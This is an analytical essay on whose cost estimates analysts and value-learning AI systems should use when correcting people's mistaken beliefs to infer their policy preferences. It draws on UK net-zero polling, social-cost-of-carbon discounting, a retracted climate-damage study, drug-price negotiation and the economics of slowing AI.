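# Whose Cost Estimates Should Be Used When Correcting People's Beliefs to Learn Their Preferences

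## What it means to correct beliefs about cost, and where the analyst's figure enters

What people think of a public policy depends partly on what they want and partly on what they expect it to cost them. Belief-corrected elicitation tries to estimate what people would prefer if their factual beliefs, here about cost, were more accurate. Political scientists have worked on it since the 1990s, mostly with opinion surveys. Economists study it with experiments, and artificial intelligence researchers face the same problem when they build systems that learn what people want. All of them need a source for the more accurate belief. For costs, they usually use an analyst's figure, but for many climate, health and technology policies, other competent analysts have different figures.

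Britain's net-zero law is a well-documented case. In 2019, as Halliday recounts in *The real cost of net zero*, Theresa May's government amended the Climate Change Act to set a legal target of emitting no more greenhouse gas by 2050 than the country removes from the atmosphere. Every year since, the polling company Deltapoll has asked samples of British adults the same question about the law. The question explains that net zero involves "heavily cutting the use of fossil fuels" and removing whatever emissions remain, then asks whether the respondent approves of the law. It doesn't state a cost, so respondents have to rely on their own estimates.

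Fisher (2026), in *Net Zero by 2050 law loses majority support*, reports that approval of the law rose from 60% in 2019 to 65% in 2020, then fell to 59% in 2023, and later to 54%, 52% and, in August 2026, 46%. Disapproval rose from 8% to 19% between the first and last waves. Deltapoll interviewed 2,032 adults online for the latest wave (*Approval of Net Zero*, 2026), and the 2019 sample was about as large, so sampling error of two or three points either way cannot account for the 14-point fall in approval.

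A loss of faith in climate science cannot explain the decline in approval either. The share of people who accept that climate change is happening and is mostly due to humans was 61% in 2019 and 60% in 2026, and Fisher finds that most of the decline came from within that group. At least two explanations remain. People may care less about cutting emissions than they did, or they may now expect it to cost more. Fisher suspects that the leaders of the Conservatives and Reform UK contributed to the decline, but a politician who attacks net zero could be changing either what followers want or what they expect to pay.

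Other surveys give some evidence of both. In the summer 2025 wave of the British government's Public Attitudes Tracker, DESNZ, the energy department, found that 69% expected the transition to raise their living expenses in the short term. The share expecting short-term harm to the economy had risen from 37% to 41% in a year. By summer 2026, DESNZ (2026) put it at 39%, so on this measure pessimism had stopped growing while approval of the law kept falling. On values, King's College London's *UK's sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies* (2026) reports that the share of people at least fairly worried about climate change fell from 83% in 2021 to 72% in 2025. The share who said that a commitment to strong climate action would make them likelier to back a party, despite higher energy costs, fell from 52% to 44% in a single year. That last question does not fully isolate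 values, because it mentions higher costs without giving an amount. A respondent who used to picture an extra £100 a year and now pictures £500 could change the answer without caring any less about the climate. Beliefs about cost and values probably both changed, but the published figures do not show how much of the fall is due to each.

### The basic model

In the simplest model, a person supports a policy if their willingness to pay, w, is greater than their believed cost, b. Willingness to pay is the highest cost at which they would still want the policy, and believed cost is the cost they have in mind when answering. To correct the belief, an analyst replaces b with a reference estimate, c, which the analyst treats as correct, and checks whether w is greater than c. The result is the person's informed preference, at least as far as cost goes.

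Suppose someone for whom w is £300 a year and b is £500 says no to the policy. Analyst A estimates the cost at £200, which is less than £300, and so records a corrected yes. Analyst B estimates £400 and records a corrected no. Both analysts heard the same answer from the same person and agree about what the policy is worth to that person. Their verdicts differ only because their cost estimates do, and nothing in the survey can show which estimate is right.

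Some disagreements among analysts don't change the recorded answer. Had B said £250, both would have recorded a yes. For a whole population, corrected support is the share of people whose w exceeds c, so the gap between A's result and B's is the share whose w lies between £200 and £400. The choice of figure hardly matters if few people fall in that band, but it can decide whether the policy has a majority if a third of the public does.

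The model also shows why the Deltapoll series is hard to interpret. Suppose our respondent approved of the law in 2019 but not in 2026. The person's values may have changed, with w falling from £600 to £300 while b stayed at £500. Or w may have been £300 all along while b rose from £200 to £500. In that case the person's values did not change, and if A is right about the cost, the no in 2026 rests on a mistake. The poll answers would be the same either way.

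Britain has its own A and B. The Climate Change Committee (CCC), the government's statutory adviser, puts the cost of reaching net zero at £108 billion from 2025 to 2050, or about 0.2% of GDP. Turver (2026), in *The Cost of Net Zero*, a briefing for the free-market Institute of Economic Affairs, objects that this figure depends on "heroic estimates" of how cheap renewables will be. Turver also points out that the Committee once put the cost of a less ambitious target, an 80% cut, at £1.5 trillion. A rejoinder from the London School of Economics, *Institute of Economic Affairs uses absurd assumptions to mislead the media*, quotes a warning that estimates built on different baselines can't be compared directly. The warning is fair, but it also shows why an outsider would struggle to choose between the estimates. The official figure also changes over time. The Office for Budget Responsibility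 (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog, takes its costs from the Committee, and Carbon Brief's *OBR: Net zero is much cheaper than thought for UK* notes that the OBR calls the latest ones "significantly lower" than before, so an analyst who had corrected the public's beliefs with the older figure would have to correct them again.

Public debate tends to leave out this uncertainty. *The UK's net zero communications challenge*, a study by the communications firm FGS Global, found that Britons on average guess that net zero will take 28% of GDP by 2050, and compared that with the Climate Change Committee's 0.2%. In September 2025 a Greenpeace campaigner told MPs that the public misunderstands "the true costs of climate action", citing research in which people's guess was 140 times the Climate Change Committee's prediction (Energy Security and Net Zero Committee, *Building support for the energy transition*,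 2025). The public's guess is very likely far too high, since even the Climate Change Committee's critics put the cost nowhere near 28% of GDP. But "far too high" doesn't give a value for c, and correcting the beliefs of people whose w lies between the rival expert figures requires one. The 28% figure may also not be anyone's b, because few people think about their bills as a share of GDP, and a guess in an unfamiliar unit may have little to do with what they had in mind when they said yes or no to the policy.

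### Two ways of making the correction

One method is to inform people and then ask them. In an experiment, a researcher asks respondents what they think the policy costs, gives a randomly chosen half the reference estimate, asks about the cost again, and compares support in the two halves. Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2023), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, survey this literature and advise on each step, including how to measure whether beliefs moved and how to guard against respondents who say what they think the researcher wants to hear. Deliberative polling, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, is a slower version in which a sample of the public reads balanced briefing material, questions experts, discusses the issue in small groups and answers the survey again.

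In both forms, respondents hear the analyst's figure and are free to doubt it. If the person in the example hears £200 and moves only halfway towards it from £500, b becomes £350, which is still above £300, so the answer is still no.

The other method adjusts respondents' answers statistically, without trying to change their beliefs. The analyst measures b for everyone in the sample, estimates how support varies with b among people of similar age, income, party and so on, and predicts what support would be if everyone's b were c. The older studies in political science used general knowledge instead of cost. They scored respondents on a short quiz about politics and used the opinions of well-informed people of the same background to predict how each respondent would answer if well informed. These studies use no cost figure, but the analyst still decides what counts as being informed. Sturgis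 (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, applied this approach and deliberative polling to the same respondents, and under both, political awareness made a large difference to opinion across several policy areas.

Published British figures allow a crude version of the adjustment. In late 2025, YouGov's *How far does the public support net zero* reported 60% support overall. Support was 41% among people who expected net zero to leave them worse off, 72% among those who expected no effect on themselves, and 94% among those who expected to gain. An analyst convinced that the policy will leave the typical household no worse off could apply the middle group's rate to everyone and report corrected support of 72%. Another analyst, convinced that nearly everyone will lose, could report 41% from the same table. YouGov did neither, and neither number deserves much trust, because the adjustment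 assumes that expecting a loss causes opposition. Some of the causation surely runs the other way, because people who dislike net zero for other reasons are readier to believe that it will cost them money. Controlling for age or party only partly solves this problem.

The two methods can give different results even when the analyst uses the same figure for both. In a French survey on a carbon tax, *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs* (Douenne and Fabre, 2020) estimated that correcting three mistaken beliefs would produce majority approval, but actually giving respondents information persuaded only a small minority.

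### Inferring what people value and judging the policy

In the £300 example, w was known from the start, but in practice nobody observes it. The analyst has only a yes or no answer and must infer from it what the person values. That inference has to use b, even if b is mistaken, because the respondent was reacting to b and not to the true cost. Judging the policy is a separate task, which uses the true cost and no longer needs b once the analyst knows w.

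Suppose first that the analyst gets b wrong. Our respondent said no with £500 in mind, which shows that w is at most £500. An analyst who assumes that the respondent had A's £200 in mind will conclude that w is at most £200, when in fact it is £300. Now suppose the government redesigns the policy to deliver the same benefits for £250, and every expert accepts that figure. The respondent would want the new version, but the analyst would conclude that they would not. Better cost estimates will not fix this, because the error is in the analyst's estimate of how much the respondent values the policy. The error can also affect predictions about other policies, if the analyst infers that someone who puts so little value on cutting emissions will oppose other climate measures too.

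An error in c does a different kind of damage. Suppose the analyst has w right at £300, adopts A's cost estimate of £200 and records a yes, but the bill comes to £400. The person then pays £100 more than the policy was worth to them. If the analyst instead adopts B's £400 and the true cost is £200, the person misses a policy that would have left them £100 better off. These losses are real, and may be permanent where the government has already built the power stations. But the record of w is still correct, so anyone with a better cost estimate can quickly rerun the comparison and get the right answer. It therefore makes sense to store what people value separately from any verdict that depends on a disputed cost.

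If an analyst uses the same figure, c, as both the cost respondents believed and the corrected cost, the correction changes no answers. The analyst will read every no as showing that w is no higher than c, so the corrected verdict is also no. By the same reasoning, every yes stays a yes.

Even if b is measured perfectly, one answer only sets a limit on w. Someone who says no at £500 might have a w of £450, which would satisfy both A and B, or a w of £50, which would satisfy neither. The analyst can narrow the range by asking for the highest cost the person would accept, or by asking the same person about several costs. The statistical method instead compares people who hold different beliefs, which works only if those who expect high costs want the policy as much as those who expect low costs. The YouGov figures give reason to doubt that they do.

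### The same problem in AI

Value learning means building AI systems that infer what people want from their choices, statements or feedback. The best-known technique, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for goals that would explain a person's behaviour, usually assuming that the person acts effectively to get what they want. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, explain that such learning always requires assumptions about how preferences relate to observed behaviour, partly because people can hold false beliefs. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. Ben may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. His action is the same either way, just as someone may say no to a policy because of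 a low w or a high b.

A system can infer a person's preferences if it has a good account of what the person believed. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) simulates two people who have the same goal on a grid. One of them wrongly thinks there is always a very short path to the goal from any corner, and so prefers routes that lead to corners. Although the two choose differently, a learning method that allows for their different expectations recovers the same goal from both. Much work in the field still starts from optimal behaviour. For instance, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) infers how agents weigh several values from optimal behaviour in two synthetic environments. That is a reasonable place to start, but a system that assumed real people behave optimally would be prone to mistake an overestimate of the cost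 for indifference to the benefit.

Suppose the system gets past this and knows both what a person wants and what the person wrongly believes. It still has to decide how to act. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help someone smoke if they do so only because they falsely believe smoking is nearly harmless. In that case the medical facts, at least, are not in dispute. The cost of net zero is, so a system advising on it would have to pick a cost before it could say what the person would want if better informed. It would then be in the position of analyst A or analyst B.

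There are five main answers to the question of whose figure to use:

- Use the experts' best estimate, because it is more likely to be close to the truth than anything else available.
- Use people's own estimates, because weighing up facts is part of making a political judgement and an analyst who does it for them is being paternalistic.
- Draw only those conclusions that hold under every credible estimate, which with A and B both credible means no verdict for someone with a w of £300 and a yes for someone with a w of £450.
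- Ask people what they would want at each of several possible costs, and publish the share in favour at each one without choosing among them.
- Let a procedure that the parties have agreed on in advance set the figure, so that its authority does not depend on everyone thinking it correct.

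## Why experts disagree about what a policy costs

Analysts A and B, who put the cost of the same policy at £200 and £400 a year, could disagree for several reasons, and more research would settle only some of them. It helps to sort the disagreements into four kinds:

- **Data.** A and B use different measurements or forecasts as inputs, or one of them has a number wrong. Turver's complaint that the Climate Change Committee expects renewables to be too cheap is a dispute about data.
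- **Model structure.** A and B put the same numbers into different equations. One may assume that an economy recovers from a heatwave within a year, and the other that it never catches up.
- **Scope.** A and B count different things: whose costs, over what period, and compared with what alternative. The warning from the London School of Economics about estimates with different baselines concerns scope.
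- **Ethical parameters.** A and B agree about who would lose what and when, but weigh the losses differently. They may disagree about how much a loss in 2125 matters today, or whether £100 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one.

When experts' estimates differ because they count different costs, the experts often don't really disagree. If one counts only energy bills and another adds taxes, £200 and £400 can both be right. Ethical parameters, such as how much weight to give people born in 2100, cause more trouble when correcting beliefs to learn preferences. A respondent can't be mistaken about that weight in the same sense that they can be mistaken about the price of wind turbines. An analyst who moves a respondent to a figure that contains such a parameter replaces some of the respondent's values with the analyst's own, while claiming to correct a belief.

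### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the harm, in today's money, that one extra metric ton of carbon dioxide does for as long as it affects the climate. A climate policy avoids some of this harm, so the social cost of carbon is used to calculate the policy's benefits. A rule that costs $100 for every ton it prevents is worth having only if the social cost of carbon is above $100.

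Kemp and Van Doren (2025), in *How Should We Value the Future?*, describe how GIVE, a model that underlies the most recent official US estimate, arrives at a figure:

1. It projects population, economic growth and greenhouse gas emissions to the year 2300.
2. It converts the emissions into changes in temperature and sea level.
3. It converts those changes into a sum of money lost in each year.
4. It repeats all this with one extra ton of carbon dioxide in 2020, and subtracts the first set of losses from the second.
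5. It discounts each year's extra loss to its value in 2020 and adds up the results.

GIVE does this 10,000 times with different growth rates, climate responses and so on, because nobody knows the right inputs.

The official US figure for a ton emitted in 2020 was $42 under Obama and $7 or less in Trump's first term. The Biden administration first set it at $51, then raised it to $190 in a 2023 analysis by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The figure fell to $7 partly because Trump's officials counted only harm inside the United States. Most of the rise from $51 to $190 came from lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2%. When Kemp and Van Doren ran GIVE at 3%, they got $78, which suggests that only about a fifth of that rise came from newer science and modelling.

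In January 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14154 directed federal agencies to stop considering the social cost of carbon when they assess regulations. An economist who worked on the Biden administration's estimate argues in the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Social Cost of Carbon Is Gone* that this may be no great loss. The models can produce almost any number if one reasonable assumption replaces another, the economist writes, and nobody can meaningfully price effects centuries away. But the economist rejects the Trump administration's next step, rolling back climate rules, because a harm that nobody can quantify may still be very large. Governments try to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, for example, without a dollar estimate of nuclear war.

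### How wide the spread is

Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates of this cost from 147 studies published between 2000 and 2020. The mean was $132 a ton and the median was $39, because a minority of very high estimates pulls up the mean. They also surveyed the 176 people who wrote those studies. Most of the 68 who responded thought the published figures were too low, mainly because the models leave out important factors such as tipping points in the climate and natural goods that money cannot replace.

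The team then reweighted the published estimates to match the modelling choices and discount rates that experts favour. This gave a mean of $283, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874. The mean also depends heavily on the method. When 48 of the experts gave their own best estimates, the average was $142. When the team combined the experts' modelling preferences with the published literature using a different statistical method, which the team regards as more limited, the mean was $633. An analyst who wants to use "the experts' figure" could defend $142, $283 or $633 from the same survey.

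The 2026 edition of Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)* contains 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their mean is $411 per ton of carbon, or about $112 per ton of carbon dioxide, because a ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide. An analyst who confused the two units would give respondents a figure almost four times too high. The most common estimates are much lower than the mean, at roughly $14 to $20 per ton of carbon dioxide, and about 1% of estimates imply that emissions do net good. The papers new to this edition average about $171. An analyst who relied on the older literature would therefore use a noticeably lower number, though newer papers are not always better.

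Moore and colleagues also worked out which choices explain the spread. Discounting accounted for 25% of the variation they could explain, more than any other single choice. The choice of model, together with how researchers handled uncertainty about models, accounted for 24%, and assumptions about whether climate damage slows economic growth accounted for another 13%.

### Discounting and the weight given to the poor

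Discounting converts a future harm into an equivalent sum today. At a discount rate of r, a harm of H dollars in t years has a present value of H / (1 + r)^t. Suppose a ton of carbon dioxide does $1,000 of harm 100 years from now. The present value of that harm is $138 at a 2% rate, $52 at 3%, and $20 at 4%. Doubling the rate from 2% to 4% cuts the present value to about a seventh, although the people harmed lose the same amount.

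Many economists choose the rate with the Ramsey formula:

r = ρ + η × g

Here ρ is the rate at which well-being counts for less just because it comes later, g is the growth rate of the economy, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to a richer person. If people in 2100 will be much richer than we are, a high η implies that we should sacrifice less for them. A forecast of g can turn out right or wrong, but ρ and η are judgements about whose welfare matters and how much.

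The Stern Review, a 2006 report for the British government, used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for η and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The economist William Nordhaus preferred 5.5% and concluded that climate policy should be much more moderate. He attributed the difference to the discount rate, not to a different view of the science or economics.

Kemp and Van Doren tested this with GIVE. They left the emissions, warming, damage and growth alone and changed only ρ and η, within the range that other researchers have proposed. They got these values for the social cost of carbon, in dollars per ton:

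| | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.1% | 279 | 114 | 88 |
| ρ = 0.5% | 171 | 77 | 59 |
| ρ = 1% | 104 | 51 | 39 |

Ethics alone can therefore change the figure sevenfold. *Meta-emulation* (Tol, 2025) allows a comparison with the effect of a factual input. Across the published estimates, adding one percentage point to ρ lowers the median by about $18 per ton of carbon dioxide, while raising the damage from 2.5°C of warming by 1% of GDP increases it by about $5. Damage would have to rise by more than 3% of GDP to offset a one-point rise in impatience.

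Concern for the poor can raise or lower the social cost of carbon. It lowers the estimate in the Ramsey formula, because the models assume that future people will be richer, so their losses count for less. But climate change does most harm in poor countries, and Moore and colleagues found that giving extra weight to losses there more than doubles the estimate on average. The Biden estimate was calculated without this weighting, from what people would pay to avoid damage, so the losses of people with little money counted for less. Germany's environment agency weights losses by income, and its main estimate is $223. The figure rises to $777 if the agency also sets ρ to zero.

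Some economists try to avoid the ethical question by taking the discount rate from financial markets. The 3% rate came from the average return on ten-year US government bonds between 1973 and 2003, after inflation, and the cut was justified by returns closer to 2% in later years. Market returns matter because $10 trillion invested at 3% a year would grow to about $190 trillion in a century, so spending it now to prevent $100 trillion of damage then would leave our descendants worse off. At 2% it would grow to only about $70 trillion, and preventing the damage would be the better choice. But no investment safely pays out to people a hundred years from now, and interest rates mostly reflect the saving plans of well-off people alive today. Market data also doesn't settle the rate, since Nordhaus now gets a preferred rate of 4.5% from the same bond yields from which the Biden administration got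 2%.

Kemp and Van Doren conclude that, as far as economics goes, any discount rate is as legitimate as any other. They are right about ρ and η, but the conclusion goes a little too far, because a rate based on an absurd growth forecast is mistaken. Economists in one survey recommended a discount rate of 2.3% on average. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement about sea levels would be, because they are partly agreeing on an ethical view.

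Suppose a respondent accepts all the climate science in GIVE, thinks a ton of carbon dioxide does $78 of harm, and opposes a rule that costs $100 a ton. An analyst says the true figure is $183 and records an informed preference in favour of the rule. But both figures are GIVE results, the respondent's with a ρ of 0.8% and an η of 1.57, and the analyst's with 0.2% and 1.24. The respondent had no false belief to correct. The analyst could have corrected a belief about how much damage a ton does in 2050 or 2100, which is a factual matter, and left the respondent to decide how much those years count.

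### Different models and different scope

Even if everyone agreed about ethics, economists would still disagree about how heat affects an economy over time. Suppose hot weather cuts a country's output by 1% every year for 50 years. If the country recovers fully each time, output in the fiftieth year is 1% lower than it would have been. If the losses are permanent and accumulate, it is almost 40% lower. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses four equations in which warming lowers the level of GDP and two in which it lowers the growth rate. In the two growth equations, the researchers had to cap a country's possible gain at 500% of its GDP, which suggests how large compounded effects can become. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) describes a middle position, in which growth slows for some years and then returns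 to its old rate.

More data should eventually narrow this disagreement, but for now a single modelling choice can change an estimate greatly. *Climate damage cost up to 4 times higher*, a Down To Earth article on a scientific review from October 2026, reports that projected losses by 2100 under high warming rose from about 11% of GDP to about 40% when researchers added global average temperature to models that had used only local weather.

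In the same review, one model puts the social cost of carbon in 2025 at $194 if the world adopts efficient climate policies and $437 if it carries on as it is. Neither figure is a correction of the other, because they assume different futures. Estimates also differ in what they leave out. The US damage estimates in *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* omit goods that nobody buys or sells, and the Biden figure omitted migration and conflict. A respondent who worries mainly about wars over water therefore learns nothing about that risk from hearing that a ton does $190 of harm.

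### The retraction of a leading damage estimate

In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They used economic records from regions within countries instead of national totals, and looked at rainfall and daily temperature swings as well as average temperature. They projected that climate change would make world income 19% lower by mid-century than it would otherwise be, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, the loss would be 62% by 2100, about three times what similar studies had found.

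The Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of 147 central banks and supervisors, publishes scenarios that help banks test how they would cope with climate change. In November 2024, it adopted the new damage estimates (NGFS 2024). According to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS scenarios and the damage done*, this raised the network's projected losses to 15% of world GDP by 2050 and 30% by 2100, three times its earlier estimates.

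In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. The first, by Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang, found that the economic figures for Uzbekistan from 1995 to 1999 were wrong because they had been converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. This produced a false jump in 2000, when the data switched to a different source. Uzbekistan has a tiny share of the world economy, but according to Il Bo Live's *Il costo del cambiamento climatico resta alto*, dealing with its data lowered the projected loss for 2100 to 23%, in line with earlier research.

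Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, objected to the statistics. The study had about 20 regions per country and treated each as a nearly independent piece of evidence. But regions of the same country tend to boom and slump together for reasons unrelated to the weather. After allowing for everything in the study's model, Schötz measured an average correlation between them of 0.65, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step. The study therefore had much less information than its number of observations suggested. When Schötz corrected for this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The difference in damage between high and low emissions, which was projected to become clear by 2049 in the original study, did not become clear before 2100.

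Kotz, Levermann and Wenz accepted most of the criticism and revised their work. They corrected the Uzbek data, added controls, and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) gives the new mid-century loss as 17%, with the likely range widening from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the annual loss at $32 trillion, down from $38 trillion but still about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C. *Nature* decided the changes were too large for a correction, and the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025.

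Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision had not solved the problem, because the missing correlations come from regions sharing an economy rather than being close together. The researchers replied that correlation fades with distance. Schötz's published figures suggest how both claims could be true. Regions more than 1,000 km apart showed almost no correlation if they were in different countries, but a correlation of 0.66 if they were in the same country. Since most distant pairs are in different countries, averaging all distant pairs would hide the large correlations within Russia, China or the United States. If that is what happened, even the 6–31% range is too narrow.

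PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the team would submit a new version for peer review. The update notes on PIK's page for the original study list the retraction but no replacement. NGFS (2025) warned users of its scenarios about the retraction and promised a new method for the next edition, due at the end of 2026. Other researchers still defend loss estimates of this size. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* reports that the institute's own projections, based on different data, are of the same order of magnitude.

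The change in the range matters more for correcting beliefs than the small change in the central estimate. Suppose a respondent in 2024 expected climate change to cost the world 8% of its income by mid-century. An analyst using the *Nature* paper would have called that a mistake, because it was below the likely range of 11–29%. A year later, the same answer would have been inside the revised range, although the climate had hardly changed.

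### How many new drugs price negotiation would prevent

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 lets Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, negotiate the prices of some of the drugs it spends most on. Lower prices reduce drug companies' revenue and so their incentive to develop new drugs. The drugs patients will miss as a result are part of the policy's cost, and estimates of how many there will be differ enormously.

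The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, expected about 13 fewer new drugs over 30 years, out of roughly 1,300. The economists Tomas Philipson and Troy Durie, at the University of Chicago, analyzed an earlier version of the law in 2021 and expected 135 fewer by 2039. The change in the law explains little of the gap, since the CBO expected only about 10 fewer drugs under the earlier version. The gap is also larger than it looks, because the estimates cover different periods. The CBO expected one fewer drug in the first decade, five fewer in the second and seven fewer in the third, so its total by 2039 would be only four or five.

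Most of the gap comes from how strongly research responds to revenue in each model. Philipson and Durie estimated that companies would lose 12% of their revenue, and assumed from earlier studies that each 1% lost would reduce research spending by about 1.5%. Research spending would then fall by 18.5%. If about 40 new drugs a year would otherwise appear, losing 18.5% of them over 18 years means roughly 135 fewer drugs. The CBO instead modelled a company's decision at each stage of development, where it continues if the expected revenue exceeds the remaining costs. A company will usually continue with a drug in late trials even at a lower price, because it has already spent most of the money. In one simulation, the CBO cut the expected returns on the most profitable fifth of drugs by 15–25%, and the number of new drugs fell by only 0.5% in the first decade and by 8% in the third.

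Better evidence on how companies respond could narrow the gap between these estimates, but it would not settle how much the missing drugs matter. Philipson and Durie converted them into 331.5 million lost years of life, while the CBO estimated only the number of drugs. Anyone who goes beyond that number has to decide how to weigh a patient who cannot afford an existing drug against a future patient whom a new one might have saved.

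### What it would cost to slow AI down

Estimates of the cost of regulating or slowing AI depend heavily on forecasts of how much AI will add to the economy and how likely it is to cause a catastrophe.

A useful starting point for estimating the effect on growth is the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He estimated that within ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the work in the economy, saving about 14% of the cost of that work. Multiplying the two gives a productivity gain of about 0.66%. AI systems can do far more now than in 2024, and an analyst who expects them to take on half of all work would get a gain of about 7% from the same formula. With US output at roughly $85,000 a person, postponing the gain by a year would cost each American about $560 under Acemoglu's estimate and about $6,000 under the higher one.

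Experts' estimates of the risk of catastrophe differ by a similar factor. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a person with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones converted such risks into dollars using the value that US regulators place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per person. Jones concluded that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger can be justified even when ignoring the benefits to future generations.

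Suppose a one-year delay removed a tenth of the risk. The delay would be worth about $30,000 a person for someone who accepts the specialists' 3%, and about $3,800 for someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38%. It would bring a net gain of more than $29,000 a person with the specialists' risk estimate and Acemoglu's growth estimate, but a net loss of about $2,000 with the superforecasters' risk estimate and the higher growth estimate. The one-tenth reduction is only an illustration, and delay could increase the risk instead if it allowed a less careful developer to take the lead.

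Values affect this estimate too, through η, the same parameter that appears in the Ramsey formula. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones imagined an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction each year it runs. If η is 1, the best plan is to run it for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If η is 2, extra wealth loses its value relative to staying alive much sooner, and society should switch the AI off after about four and a half years.

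## The case for using the best expert estimate

A respondent who expects a policy to cost £500 a year is wrong whether analyst A's £200 or analyst B's £400 is right. People who favour using the experts' best estimate start from cases like this. Their argument has three premises:

1. People want policies for their results, including what they will have to pay.
2. If someone's preference rests on a false belief about the results, acting on it does not serve that person.
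3. Experts' estimates of the results are, on average, closer to the truth than other people's.

If all three are true, an analyst who wants to serve people should replace people's own cost estimates with the experts' and act on the resulting preferences. If A is right, someone who would pay £300 but expects a cost of £500 is giving up £100 a year, a loss they would not knowingly have chosen.

Much of the evidence for the third premise concerns risks to health. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, reviews studies in which Paul Slovic and colleagues told people that about 50,000 Americans a year died in motor accidents, then asked them to estimate the deaths from 40 other causes. People overestimated deaths from tornadoes, botulism and homicide, and underestimated deaths from stroke, asthma and diabetes, partly because dramatic deaths come to mind more easily. Sunstein also describes how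 the Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts in the late 1980s. The public's top five health concerns included radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents, which the experts did not rank. The public put indoor radon near the bottom, though the experts rated it a high risk. Sunstein concludes that sensible policy will usually follow the statistical evidence rather than public opinion.

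The studies of causes of death are better evidence than the agency's comparison, because their estimates can be checked against official records, whereas the comparison shows only that two groups disagreed. The cost of a future policy can't be checked yet, so the third premise depends on separate evidence about how accurate official forecasts have been in the past.

### Correcting means and leaving ends alone

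*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein 2020) answers the charge of paternalism by distinguishing means paternalism, which corrects people's judgement about how to get what they want, from ends paternalism, which overrides what they want. Means paternalism works like a GPS device, which helps drivers reach a destination they have already chosen. Sunstein borrows an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, in which Norma prefers apples to pears but mistakenly picks a red box that holds a pear. Giving her the yellow box, which holds an apple, respects her taste and corrects only her belief about the boxes.

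Correcting a believed cost seems to help in the same way, since the analyst changes what respondents think the policy costs but not what they would be willing to pay for it. Sunstein's working presumption is that outsiders should treat each of us as the best judge of our own well-being, so long as we are adequately informed and sufficiently free of biases, and a respondent whose cost estimate is off by £300 is not adequately informed.

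Sunstein admits that the line between means and ends can be hard to draw. Norma may want the apple because she thinks it is healthier, and she could be wrong about that too. Almost any choice can be described as a means to a good life if the description is general enough, so a regulator could override nearly anything and call it a correction of means. The line is fairly clear for a household's energy bill but much less clear for the social cost of carbon, which depends on a discount rate.

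The presumption also covers only choices people make for themselves, such as which car to buy. A vote on a carbon tax affects everyone, which is a further reason to correct voters' mistakes, because they harm other people too. But voters may therefore care about much more than their own bills.

Johansson-Stenman (2003), in *Should policy be concerned with objective or subjective risks?*, goes further than Sunstein. He assumes that policy should aim at people's expected welfare rather than at satisfying their preferences, and accepts that this sometimes means paternalism. But he still counts the effects of false beliefs. People suffer from fear even when the danger is small, as in Happyville, the economist Paul Portney's imaginary town whose residents dread a harmless substance in their water. False beliefs also affect people's own decisions. A family that wrongly expects net zero to cost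 it £500 a year may worry about money and put off buying things it could afford. On this view, whether the policy is worth having depends on its true cost, but the family's worry also reduces its welfare, and relieving that worry may justify spending money on informing people.

Economists have also used informed choice as a practical standard. In a 2015 experiment, Hunt Allcott and Dmitry Taubinsky told some lightbulb buyers how much efficient bulbs save on electricity, and compared their choices with those of buyers who were not told. They treated the informed choices as the guide to what was good for buyers, and used them to judge policies such as subsidies and bans. This was easier than correcting beliefs about net zero, partly because anyone can measure how much electricity a bulb uses, so the reference estimate was not very controversial. The economists also observed what people chose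 after hearing the facts, so they did not have to predict what people would choose if they believed those facts.

### The diamond in the box

Yudkowsky (2004) relies on the same idea in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, an early proposal that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He illustrates the first condition with Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses that it's in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would fulfill his request but leave him disappointed. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is for box A and his volition is for box B.

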